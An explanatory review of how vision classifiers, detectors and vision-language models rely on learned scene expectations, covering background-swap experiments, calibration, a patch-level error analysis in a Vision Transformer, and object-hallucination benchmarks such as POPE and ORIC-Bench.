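# How Learned Scene Expectations Mislead Vision Models, and How Manipulated Scenes Exploit Them

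## What a scene prior is and how a vision model learns one

Computer vision models learn to name what is in an image from large collections of labelled or captioned photographs. Things mostly appear in their usual places in these photographs, such as sheep in fields and keyboards in front of monitors. From how often things appear together, a model learns which objects are likely in which surroundings. This is its *scene prior*. The *local evidence* is the information in the pixels of the object itself. An object is *congruent* with its scene if it fits and *incongruent* if it does not. The prior and the evidence usually agree on ordinary images, and this report is about the images where they disagree.

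In a well-known early example from 2018, Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics, ran photographs through the image tagger in Microsoft's Azure cloud service and published the results on her blog, AI Weirdness. The tagger reported sheep in pictures of green hills that had none; Shane zoomed in on one picture and checked every speck. It also mislabelled real animals in unusual places, tagging sheep indoors as cats, sheep on leashes as dogs, and goats in trees as birds. Shane's explanation was that the training pictures labelled "sheep" also contained a lot of pasture, and that the network had learned "a sort of treeless grassiness" instead of the animal. The post spread widely, helped by a reprint in Nautilus, *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018). Shane picked the examples and couldn't see Microsoft's training data, so the post doesn't show how often such errors happened, but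 her account of the cause has held up fairly well.

### From pixels to an answer

An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list. It takes in the image as a grid of numbers and computes a score for each label through many layers of arithmetic, whose weights come from training. It then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one and chooses the label with the highest probability. That probability is the model's *confidence*.

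This procedure does not separate the object from the rest of the picture. A Vision Transformer, for instance, cuts the image into square patches. One extra token, a list of numbers that belongs to no patch, collects information from all the patches for the final decision, including those that show grass as well as those that show wool. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) describes this design and studies what goes wrong when the token collects that information.

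CLIP, an OpenAI model that many later systems build on, can classify images without a fixed list of labels. Its image encoder and text encoder learn from captioned images to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. To classify a photograph, a user writes each candidate label as a caption, such as "a photo of a sheep", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector best matches the image's. The captions in its training data describe whole photographs, including the surroundings.

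An object detector draws boxes around objects and names each one. Older detectors slid a window across the image and classified each crop separately, which largely excluded the surroundings. In the DETR family of newer transformer detectors, a network first extracts features from the whole image and flattens them into a sequence of tokens. An encoder then mixes information across all the tokens, a decoder uses the result to update a fixed set of learned "object queries", and shared final layers turn each query into a class label and a box. The features used to label a box therefore already include information from the whole scene. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), which introduced DETR, presents this use of global context as a strength.

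A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design, which consists of a vision encoder, a small "merger" network and a large language model. The encoder turns the image into vectors, the merger compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one token of the size the language model uses, and the language model produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time. In the previous generation of the same family, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors are placed in the language model's input just like text tokens. A VLM can therefore learn a scene prior both from its encoder's training images and from its language model's training text, where sheep also tend to be in fields.

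### Why training rewards the surroundings

Training runs the model on an image, compares the output with the correct label, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The error depends only on the answer, so it is the same whether the model identified a cow by its horns or by the meadow. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) argues that an objective that only minimises error will make a network learn any feature that helps, and that networks tend to favour simple ones. In the standard example, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), cows stand on grass in most of the training images, so detecting grass is a successful strategy. Grass is probably also easy to detect, because it fills much of the frame and looks similar across photographs, while cows turn, lie down and stand behind each other. When the object was removed from the image, six models that Bersch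 and colleagues tested still named it correctly from the background 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a model's training history matters as well as its architecture. It reports that many kinds of model may come to rely on a cue that reliably predicts the label early in training, and may rely on the same cue less when it is visible but unreliable. On this view, the strength of a scene prior comes from the regularity of the data.

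Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured that link directly. They took the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and computed for pairs of words their *pointwise mutual information*,

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose "sheep" occurs in one caption in 1,000 and "field" in one in 100. Chance alone would put them together once in 100,000 captions. If they in fact share one caption in 5,000, the ratio is 20 and the PMI is log 20. Dividing by the single frequencies matters, because otherwise a low score might only mean that one of the words is rare.

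Qu and Xie then generated about 200,000 synthetic images, each showing an object from the ImageNet label list with a second object, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the first. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the PMI of the pair (a correlation of 0.97), and was 14 percentage points higher on images in the top 5% of PMI than on those in the bottom 5%. Across four sizes of CLIP, this gap shrank only from 14.8 points in the smallest model to 13.4 in the largest. The image generator also learned from a collection of pictures and may draw unusual pairs less well, which would inflate the effect. When Qu and Xie instead pasted small pictures of the second object into real photographs, the correlation was weaker, at 0.75, but still clear.

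The effect also carried over to LLaVA-1.5, a VLM built on CLIP, with a gap of 15 points on open-ended questions. LLaVA also answered "yes" more often when the things in a question frequently occurred together. Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards "yes", but "yes" was the right answer to every question in that test, so better recognition of familiar pairs could explain part of it. Larger VLMs still have the problem, according to the survey of earlier work in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026).

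### The scene prior as odds

Bayes' rule gives a compact way to describe how surroundings and object combine. For two candidate labels it reads

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{sheep}\mid\text{object, scene})}{P(\text{dog}\mid\text{object, scene})}}_{\text{final odds}}=\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{sheep}\mid\text{scene})}{P(\text{dog}\mid\text{scene})}}_{\text{prior odds}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{object}\mid\text{sheep, scene})}{P(\text{object}\mid\text{dog, scene})}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

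where "object" stands for the pixels of the animal. The prior odds come from the scene alone. The likelihood ratio is the local evidence: how much better those pixels fit a sheep than a dog.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph shows a blurred, woolly, four-legged animal whose pixels favour sheep over dog by 4 to 1. In a field, the prior odds are 30 to 1 for sheep. Multiplying the two gives final odds of 120 to 1, so the model answers "sheep" with about 99% confidence. In a kitchen, the same pixels still favour sheep by 4 to 1, but the prior odds are 50 to 1 for dog. The final odds are 50 to 4, or 12.5 to 1, for dog, so the model answers "dog" with about 93% confidence.

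The model makes this error with high confidence because a lopsided prior produces one-sided odds, just as strong evidence would. The final probability does not show which of the two was responsible. A better view of the object can change the outcome. If the animal were sharp and close, and its pixels favoured sheep by 500 to 1, the final odds in the kitchen would be 10 to 1 for sheep. Scene priors therefore do most harm when the object is small, blurred or half hidden.

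They also help most there. If the odds match the world, about 93 in 100 ordinary kitchen photographs with this sort of blurred woolly animal show a dog, and a model that used only the animal's pixels would get those 93 wrong. Training on ordinary images pushes a model towards using the kitchen prior because the prior is usually right.

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its rate of success, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies this definition to robots. The imaginary model above could be perfectly calibrated on ordinary kitchens and still be wrong every time somebody leads a sheep into one. Its 93% reflects how often dogs and sheep turn up in kitchens when nobody is interfering. A person who chooses the scene changes those frequencies, and the model cannot detect the change.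 The same weakness appears without deliberate manipulation whenever the mix of cases in use differs from the mix in training. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) describes how a classifier's probabilities then become biased.

Real models are often further from calibration than this. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about photographs with a mean confidence of 0.999 but got 55.6% of them right. Part of that high confidence may come from computing it over very short answers. *VL-Calibration* (2026) sorted a VLM's confident mistakes by cause. Most involved attributes that were not in the image or that the model had misperceived, and fewer came from prior assumptions overriding what the image showed.

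This account describes how models behave. Researchers don't know whether a network performs this computation, and the layers of a real model mix object and surroundings long before anything like a prior or a likelihood could be measured separately. The best recent support for the form of the rule comes from a related problem. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four VLMs a question with a passage of text that supported one answer and an image that supported another. They measured each model's odds with only the text, with only the image and with neither, and used these to predict its odds with both. On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication in Bayes' rule becomes a sum, and a weighted sum explained 80 to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth. Bayes' rule without the weights,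 which counts text and image at face value, did clearly worse in all four. Barua and colleagues claim only that the framework is a useful description, not that the models reason optimally, and they tested conflicts between text and image rather than between an object and its background. For scenes, the sheep arithmetic is best taken as a guide to the direction and rough size of an error.

### Context as a design goal

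Researchers in computer vision once worked hard to put scene priors in. Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025), in *Context in object detection*, trace the idea to the 1970s and 1980s, and some early systems relied on hand-written rules about what belongs where. Torralba and Sinha (2001), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, replaced the rules with statistics. They split the image measurements into local ones, $v_L$, and those of the context, $v_C$, and wrote the probability of an object $O$ as

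$$P(O\mid v_L,v_C)=\frac{P(v_L\mid O,v_C)}{P(v_L\mid v_C)}\;P(O\mid v_C).$$

Dividing this formula for sheep by the same formula for dog cancels the denominator and leaves the odds used above. The last factor is the scene prior. It could be used to estimate which objects were likely, and where in the picture and at what size to search for them. They used context because the local pixels may not be enough to identify a distant or blurred object. People also rely on context in such cases.

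This line of work derived the prior without first recognising any objects, using a coarse summary of the whole scene called the "gist", which Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba had developed. In Torralba, Murphy and Freeman's *Using the forest to see the trees*, the gist consists of 384 numbers recording the strength of edges at different orientations and scales across a four-by-four grid. The system used these numbers to estimate the type of scene, then used the scene type to estimate how many objects of a given kind, such as cars, to expect. If it estimated from the gist that the scene very probably contained no cars, it switched off every car detection, whatever its score. This rule removes many false alarms, but it also means that the system doesn't report a car in a sufficiently unlikely place.

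Engineers still want detectors to use context. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't let the information slip away*, built a detector on the view that background information helps, and *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds scene context and the co-occurrence of objects to a detector for self-driving cars. The older systems kept the prior in a separate term that an engineer could inspect or turn down, but in a network trained end to end it is spread through the weights.

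### Three kinds of error

A misleading scene can produce three different mistakes. In a *substitution*, the model gives a visible object the name of another, as with the indoor sheep that became cats. A *hallucinated object* is one that the model reports although it is absent, like the sheep on the empty hills. An *omission* is the reverse: the object is in plain view and the model denies or overlooks it. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, show one from a commercial tagger. For a cow in an alpine pasture its top label was "Cow", at 0.99. For a cow on a beach the top five labels were "No Person", "Water", "Beach", "Outdoors" and "Seashore", all at 0.97 or above, with no cow among them. (It may have come sixth; the figure gives only five.)

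The odds calculation works for all three errors. It compares two names for one object in a substitution, and "present" with "absent" in the other two. Suppose a pale smudge on a hillside looks more like a rock than a sheep, by 3 to 1, but hills of this kind were labeled "sheep" in training ten times as often as not. The combined odds are 10 to 3 that a sheep is there, so the tagger reports one with a probability of about 77%.

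The kind of model affects which errors can occur and which ones an observer can tell apart. If a classifier must give exactly one label, it gives a wrong one when it misses the object. A tagger returns a list of words without positions, so if the list includes "cat" but not "sheep", an observer can't be sure that the model mistook the sheep for a cat. A detector also returns boxes, which usually show whether it did. A VLM can make any of the three errors, and the wording of the question partly determines which. "What animal is this?" makes a substitution more likely, while "Is there a sheep?" makes an omission more likely.

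### Manipulated scenes and adversarial perturbations

Anyone who knows which things usually appear together can try to cause these errors on purpose, by editing an image or arranging a real place. This differs from the better-known *adversarial perturbation*, a change to an image that an attacker computes to make a model err, often too small for people to notice. To compute one, the attacker generally needs the model itself, a similar model to practise on, or many chances to query the model. The perturbation exploits patterns that mean nothing to a human viewer. By contrast, anyone can see a sheep in a kitchen, and the photograph can be genuine. The kitchen can change the prior that the model applies to the sheep without changing the sheep's own pixels. A defence that searches for tampered pixels or unnatural noise therefore can't detect this kind of manipulation in a genuine photograph.

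Scene manipulation and perturbation can overlap. An attacker might add an ordinary object to a scene but use a model to compute which object to add and where. An attacker might also print a computed pattern on a poster and hang it in view of a camera. The poster is still a perturbation, but a large and physical one.

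## How the background changes the label given to an object

If a model labels a sheep photographed indoors as a cat, the cause could be the room, poor light or an odd camera angle. To isolate the effect of the background, an experiment has to change it while keeping the object the same. The first large experiments only partly did this.

### Unfamiliar and swapped backgrounds

Beery and colleagues, who reported that a tagger missed a cow on a beach, ran their main experiment with camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when triggered by motion or heat. A camera trap stays in one place, so its pictures all have nearly the same background. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish 15 kinds of animal at ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of pictures taken at those locations on other days and 41.04% of pictures from nine new locations,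 although the overall mix of species was similar.

Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered the error rate to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. This halved the gap from 22 points to 11, as one would expect if the surroundings caused much of it. But the error rate still more than doubled at new locations. The boxes still contained some background, and cropping doesn't remove differences in camera or lighting (some cameras used infrared and others a white flash). The classifier needed about 10,000 training images of a kind of animal to do as well at new locations as it did with 500 at familiar ones. An object detector trained on the same data lost less performance at new locations. Its mean average precision, a measure of how well it finds and names the animals, fell from about 77% at familiar locations to 71% at new ones.

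The new locations were ordinary habitat for the same species, so this experiment measures how much an unfamiliar background, rather than an incongruent one, hurts recognition. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) sought unusual settings. They paid almost 6,000 people to photograph household objects in their own homes. An app told each person which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the phone, all chosen at random. The resulting 50,000 images show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also labels in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind most of the work in this section. On those shared objects, six classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's own test images.

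The background doesn't explain all of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet, because a teapot on a bathroom floor may also be lying on its side. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) also found that many of the photographs contain several objects, and a classifier is marked wrong if it names any object other than the intended one. When he cropped the images to the intended object, accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. He estimated that even if the original results improved by 20 to 30 points, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. Some of that gap must come from the random rotations and viewpoints, which cropping doesn't change.

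In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) changed the background while keeping the object's pixels fixed. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, to make a dataset called ImageNet-9, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified 96.2% of the original images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% when the new background came from another image of the same class, and to 76.3% when it came from a random class. Pasting itself lowers accuracy in both cases, so the 6-point difference between them isolates the effect of a background of the wrong class. Across five networks trained on ImageNet, this difference ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points. It was larger for networks trained only on the nine classes, at 12.6 to 22.0 points.

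Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these reached 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored only about 15% on backgrounds without objects. This is good evidence that the dependence on backgrounds comes from regularities in the training images and not from the network's design.

Someone who chooses the background can mislead a network more often than an average over random backgrounds suggests. For each object, Xiao and colleagues searched for a background that would make the network label the object with the background's class, and they found one for 87.5% of the objects. A single insect background made the network label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. Xiao and colleagues also report that standard networks *require* the background on about 35% of images, meaning that the network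 classified the original image correctly but misclassified the same object on a random background. Some of that 35% is damage from pasting, because the comparison is with the untouched photograph.

### A scale from fitting to unfitting

In ImageNet-9 a background either matches the object's class or doesn't. Bersch and colleagues built ImageNet-OOC1k to measure what happens in between. They started with ImageNet photographs that came with masks marking exactly which pixels belong to the object, and used the masks to cut out 12,321 objects in 918 classes. They also made 1,137 backgrounds by removing the objects from photographs and filling the holes with plausible scenery using an inpainting program. A person supervised each one, because automatic filling often left repeated textures or bits of the object behind.

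The main experiment used 260 of these scenes. Objects from every class in the library, up to four per class, were pasted onto each scene at random positions. Each object was about half as wide or as tall as the scene. This produced 953,862 composites.

Every scene has a label left over from the object that used to be in it. The distance between a pasted object and a scene is the distance between the object's label and that leftover label, and it comes from the classifiers themselves. The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights for each label. The label's score is high when the features of the image line up with its list, so two labels with similar lists tend to score well on the same images. For labels $i$ and $j$ with weight lists $u_i$ and $u_j$, the *cosine dissimilarity* is

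$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}.$$

It is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues computed it for all pairs of labels in ten classifiers. Distances spread out more in some classifiers than in others, so they put them on a common scale before averaging:

$$D^{\text{cons}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{D^{(m)}_{ij}-\mu_m}{\sigma_m},$$

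where $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances in classifier $m$. A last step stretches the results to run from 0 to 1.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a classifier has only two weights per label, with (4, 3) for sheep, (3, 4) for goat and (−3, 4) for toaster. Each of these vectors has length 5, so the cosine distance from sheep is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 for goat and 1 − 0/25 = 1 for toaster. If the distances in this classifier have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the standardised values are −3.8 for goat and +1 for toaster. A second classifier might give −3.0 and +0.5. The averages are then −3.4 and +0.75, so in a scene that originally contained a sheep, a goat counts as near and a toaster as far.

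The labels are then ranked for each scene from 1 (nearest) to 1,000 (farthest). A meadow that once held a sheep counts as "sheep" on this scale, whatever else is in it, and the scale does not measure the meadow itself.

### What happened as the distance grew

Bersch and colleagues showed the composites to 35 models, including convolutional networks, Vision Transformers and CLIP. Accuracy fell in all of them, even CLIP, which was trained on captions. Depending on the model, accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the 25 farthest ranks than for the 25 nearest, with an average loss of 14.5 points. Averaged over scenes, the decline was steady.

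The odds of a right answer fell by about 3.7% for every 100 ranks, or by roughly a third over the whole range. This effect is far smaller than in the previous section's invented kitchen example, where moving the animal indoors changed the odds by a factor of 1,500. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is an average over many objects and the second concerns a single pair of labels. The pasted objects were also large and mostly sharp, which is when a scene prior should matter least.

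Two simpler tests show how much each part of the image contributes. The models' accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower with objects on plain black, white or noise backgrounds than with the original photographs. When the object was removed instead, accuracy was the 13.3% mentioned earlier. Across all 35 models, about a quarter of the wrong answers in this second test were among the 25 labels nearest to the missing object's, nearly nine times as many as expected by chance. The background alone can therefore suggest the right kind of thing even when it doesn't suggest the exact label. ImageNet also counts answers such as "seashore" or "valley" as errors when they describe what is in the picture, although a person might not.

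The decline is an average, and the scenes varied widely. In 184 of the 260 scenes, accuracy fell as the object got farther from the scene's label, strongly so in 129 of them. In the other 76, it tended to rise. Natural scenes were mostly in the first group, while scenes with rooms, roads and other human surroundings were more common in the second. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, whereas almost anything can turn up in a room. The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis.

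The type of model can also matter a great deal. *Diffusion classifiers* use an image generator to label pictures. They add noise to a picture, have the generator restore it once for each candidate label, and choose the label that gives the smallest restoration error across the whole picture, including the background. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), such a classifier's accuracy fell from 91.43% to 76.76% when the colours of the background changed and to 72.38% when its textures did. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, still scored 92.00% and 90.10% on the same altered images. These results are consistent with CLIP's decline on ImageNet-OOC1k, because a background with odd colours need not suggest a different object.

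### Does the pasting or the scale produce the decline?

Accuracy could also fall with distance for reasons unrelated to meaning, if the more distant objects in the composites happened to be smaller, nearer the edge or more crudely cut. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 such properties, including size, position, rotation and outline complexity. None had a correlation with distance above 0.027, and the one with the largest estimated effect could account for only 0.38 of the 14.5 points.

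A regression then controlled for the object's placement and size, and for some scenes and cut-outs being harder than others. This reduced the average decline from 14.5 points to 9.9. Most of the reduction came from controlling for individual cut-outs, so perhaps a third of the raw effect reflects which objects ended up far from which scenes. The remaining two thirds appeared in all 35 models. Visible seams didn't explain it either, since adding measurements of the contrast along the object's edge left the slope almost unchanged on a separate sample of 30,000 composites. No control could fully remove the effect of how well a particular object fits a particular scene. For example, a toaster lit from the left may look wrong in a meadow lit from the right, and such mismatches may be more common among distant pairs.

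The other worry is circularity, because eight of the ten classifiers used to build the scale were also among the 35 models tested. If the result came from testing models on their own measurements, the accuracy of those eight should have fallen much more than that of the others. It fell by 15.4 points on average, compared with 13.3 for 21 models from unrelated families. Models also declined about as much on scales built only from their own weights (11.4 points) as on other models' scales (11.1 points). The exception was ResNet-101, whose scale produced steep declines in every model. Bersch and colleagues also built scales from three networks that had learned their image features without labels, adding only a final layer trained on ImageNet labels. Accuracy fell along these scales too, by 12 points when they combined the three.

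These checks rule out the narrow kind of circularity, but every scale on which accuracy declined came from training to separate ImageNet's labels. Another way to measure how related two classes are is to count the steps between their names in WordNet, a dictionary-like database that arranges nouns in a tree. As that distance grew, accuracy fell and then rose again. It did the same when distance was based on how alike typical pictures of the two classes look. With distances from CLIP's text encoder, most models got worse and then recovered, although CLIP itself still declined overall.

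The term "semantic distance" in the paper's title is therefore a little broad. The results support a decline only with distance as image classifiers arrange the labels. This may be because a meadow that once held a sheep probably still produces features that raise the score for "sheep", and these features also raise the score of any label with similar weights. That would help a classifier recognize a goat pasted into the meadow, but not a toaster. WordNet and CLIP's text encoder arrange the labels in other ways, so there is no reason to expect their distances to track this benefit. Nobody has checked how closely the classifiers' arrangement matches what people find similar, so the 14.5-point drop can't be taken as the effect of an object looking out of place to a person.

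### When the patches are right and the answer is wrong

A model can fail on an incongruent object because it never detects the object, or because it detects the object but then loses that information. Bersch and colleagues looked for the second kind of failure inside ViT-B/16, a mid-sized Vision Transformer, using 75,000 of the composites.

ViT-B/16 has one token for each of the 196 patches in its grid, plus the extra summary token. The tokens exchange information through 12 blocks, and then the classifier uses only the summary token. The *logit lens* is a way to inspect the intermediate steps. It applies the final classifier to a token it was not intended for, such as a patch token halfway through the blocks, and shows which label that token would get.

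In the early blocks, almost no patches get the object's label. In images that the model eventually gets right with clear support, the number of patches with that label grows from about 2 to about 142 of the 196, so the label spreads well beyond the pasted object. In a second group of images, the number reaches only about 54. In this group, the summary token moves towards the correct label along with the patches until the next-to-last block. In the last block, the patches keep moving towards that label, but the summary token's closeness to it, on the distance scale described above, drops from about 48% to 23%, and the model gives the wrong answer.

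Bersch and colleagues call an error *found-but-lost* when the model gives an image the wrong label even though at least 20 patches have the right one. In these errors, the correct label typically ranks second, and it is in the top five 98.7% of the time. When fewer than 20 patches have the right label, they call the error *no detection*, and the correct label typically ranks ninth.

Found-but-lost errors occurred in 14.1% of all the composites and made up about a third of the model's errors. They became only slightly more common as the distance between object and scene grew. No-detection errors caused most of the decline in accuracy with distance. More often, a distant background seems to stop the object's label from being established in the patches at all.

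The definition of found-but-lost uses the patches' labels after the final block, but in ViT-B/16 the summary token last draws on the patches as they stand before that block. Some of the evidence in those labels may therefore have appeared too late to affect the answer. However, four other Vision Transformers showed the same pattern, and one of them has no summary token and averages its patches instead. In that model, the object's patches can fail to determine the answer only because the other patches outweigh them, which suggests that the problem does not require a summary token.

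### Swapping first and second place

If the right label is usually in second place, a rule that knew when to swap the top two could correct the answer. Bersch and colleagues noticed that in found-but-lost cases the patches supporting the second-placed label tended to sit close together, while those supporting the winner were scattered. They measured the *spread* of a label as the average distance of its patches from their common centre, in the next-to-last block. Their rule swaps the two labels when three conditions hold:

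- the winner's score is less than 1 above the runner-up's;
- the runner-up's patches are more tightly grouped, by more than one patch width on average;
- the two labels are more than 0.5 apart on the distance scale, which prevents swaps between near-synonyms such as two breeds of dog.

On the 75,000 composites, this corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 other errors, but it also made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, from about 57% to 63%.

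That *in-sample* figure probably overstates the rule's benefit, because the thresholds come from the same images that supplied the score. With the thresholds unchanged, the four other Vision Transformers gained 0.9 to 1.9 points. The rule also suits this test because every composite contains one compact object pasted onto a wide scene, so preferring labels for compact objects favors the pasted object. The same preference could cause errors in an ordinary photograph where the correct label is "seashore".

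Even a large gain on new images wouldn't show why the errors happen. A successful swap proves that intermediate layers contained enough information to find the right label, but not that the error came from the summary token giving that information too little weight. The rule only corrects the finished result and doesn't change how the token collects information. Tight grouping could be a by-product of some other difficulty, such as an object the model only partly recognises. Testing the cause would require intervening in the last block, for example by making the summary token draw more on the object's patches, and checking whether the errors disappear. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe the rule as a diagnostic probe.

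### Do the same backgrounds mislead different models?

*Noise or Signal* searched for the worst background for one model and one image at a time. Someone who wants to mislead an unknown model needs backgrounds that work more generally. Li (2026) tested whether such backgrounds exist in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*. Li cut out eight kinds of object (animals and vehicles), pasted them onto eight kinds of background, and split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves of similar strength. Li used one half to find the *hardest pairing*, the assignment of one background to each object that gave the lowest overall accuracy, and then tested the other half on that pairing.

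Pasting itself could again have affected accuracy, so Li also tested the classifiers on objects pasted back into their own photographs. Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800. In the test with 1,600 new photographs, the 14 remaining classifiers had a mean accuracy of 50.3% over random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing. The difficulty therefore carried over to new models and new photographs, although the 6.6-point difference is modest.

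The change in accuracy also varied widely between objects. The table shows the change for five of them, compared with the same object on plain grey and averaged over the 20 classifiers used to choose the pairing.

| Object | Least harmful background | Most harmful background |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | clouds, −4.2 points | building, −51.3 points |
| Cat | concrete wall, −2.0 | grass, −23.9 |
| Truck | sky, −0.5 | sea, −21.4 |
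| Car | sea, −9.4 | concrete wall, −21.0 |
| Dog | snow or sea, +0.4 | building, −2.1 |

The airplane results fit the idea of a scene prior well, since clouds hardly changed the accuracy and a building halved it. The car results don't fit, because accuracy was highest against the sea and lowest in front of a concrete wall, where cars often stand. A plausible background can evidently still reduce accuracy, perhaps through its texture or its contrast with the object. The background barely affected accuracy for dogs, possibly because of the scoring. Li added up the probabilities of the more than one hundred ImageNet labels that count as a dog, so a model that got the breed wrong was still scored as correct.

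Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the drop in accuracy on the hardest pairing. When Li removed those objects and backgrounds and searched again, the new hardest pairing still lowered accuracy, but the size of the drop was too uncertain to meet the study's criterion for transfer. So someone without access to a model could expect, from tests on other models, that some backgrounds would mislead it, but would have to choose the object as carefully as the background.

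## Reporting expected objects that are absent and missing unexpected ones

When a VLM answers a yes/no question such as "Is there a train in the image?", a wrong "no" is an omission and a wrong "yes" is a hallucinated object. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, describe both errors as conflicts between local evidence and the scene prior. They split an image $I$ into the region that holds the object and the context around it, and write the model's task as estimating

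$$P(a\mid q,I),\qquad a\in\{\text{yes},\text{no}\},\qquad I=(\text{region},\text{context}),$$

where $q$ is the question and $a$ the answer. When the region gives only weak evidence, the answer that the context favours tends to win.

Their two opening cases come from GPT-5. In a photograph of an office, the model correctly reported a computer mouse but said there was no train, although one was prominent. The train was presumably a toy or a picture, so part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a train. In a photograph of a baseball field, the model correctly said there was no car but reported a sports ball that wasn't there.

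In terms of odds, the train is like the sheep in the kitchen: the scene's odds against it outweigh the pixels in its favour.

The ball is harder, because no region of the image contains it. The only local evidence is the model's failure to find a ball anywhere in the picture, and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the model detects balls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it detects a ball in 60% of the photographs that have one and falsely detects one in 5% of those that don't. The probability of detecting nothing is then 0.40 with a ball and 0.95 without, a ratio of 0.42. If the odds that a baseball photograph contains a ball are 4 to 1, multiplying them by this ratio gives final odds of about 1.7 to 1 in favour, and the model answers "yes". A car is easier to detect, so failing to detect one is much stronger evidence that it's absent. Small objects that the scene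 strongly suggests should therefore be the easiest to hallucinate.

Li and colleagues add an explanation from recent theory about language models. If training gives credit for a right answer but none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is never worse than abstaining. When the local evidence is balanced, a model then does best by giving the answer that the scene makes more likely.

### The same photographs with different questions

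POPE, a 2023 benchmark that asks yes/no questions about 500 photographs, is the usual older test for hallucinated objects. Li and colleagues took 50 of its questions, half with the answer "yes" and half "no". They kept each photograph and its correct answer but asked about a different object. For a baseball field with both a bat and a vehicle, "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?" For a rural scene with a cow but no truck or sheep, "Is there a truck?" became "Is there a sheep?"

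They scored the answers with *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. For "yes" answers, precision is the share that are correct, recall is the share of present objects that the model finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Blind guessing scores about 50, and answering "no" to everything scores 33.3.

Four VLMs (GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-9B and Janus-Pro-7B) scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the changed ones. With only 50 questions, each lower score is uncertain by more than 10 points either way, but the drop is far larger.

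Because the photographs were identical, Li and colleagues conclude that the drop must come from breaking the match between object and scene, not from low-level visual difficulty. That doesn't follow, because the questions asked about different objects, and a vehicle beyond the outfield may be much smaller than a bat in a player's hands. In the sheep question, a model that answers "yes" may have mistaken the cow for a sheep because the two look alike, which would be a substitution and not a hallucination suggested by the countryside.

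Li and colleagues checked that the new objects fitted the scenes differently, using CLIP's similarity score between each photograph and the object's name. The average score fell from 23.83 to 20.77 for objects that were present and rose from 20.18 to 22.87 for absent ones. But CLIP computes the score from the whole photograph, including the object, so a lower score for a present object could mean that it fits the scene less well or that it is harder to see.

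### ORIC-Bench

To test this on a larger scale, Li and colleagues wrote a program that generates such questions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with a box around each labelled object. The resulting benchmark, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs, split evenly between "yes" and "no" answers. Fine-tuning a model on questions made this way improves its score somewhat.

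For a "yes" question, the program ranks the kinds of object in a photograph by the area their bounding boxes cover. It treats the larger half as context and the smaller half as candidates. GPT-5 then predicts from the names of the context objects alone whether each candidate is present, and the program keeps the candidates that GPT-5 predicts are absent. For a "no" question, the program finds the photograph most similar to a given one and uses CLIP to score how well the names of absent objects match it, then keeps the highest-scoring names.

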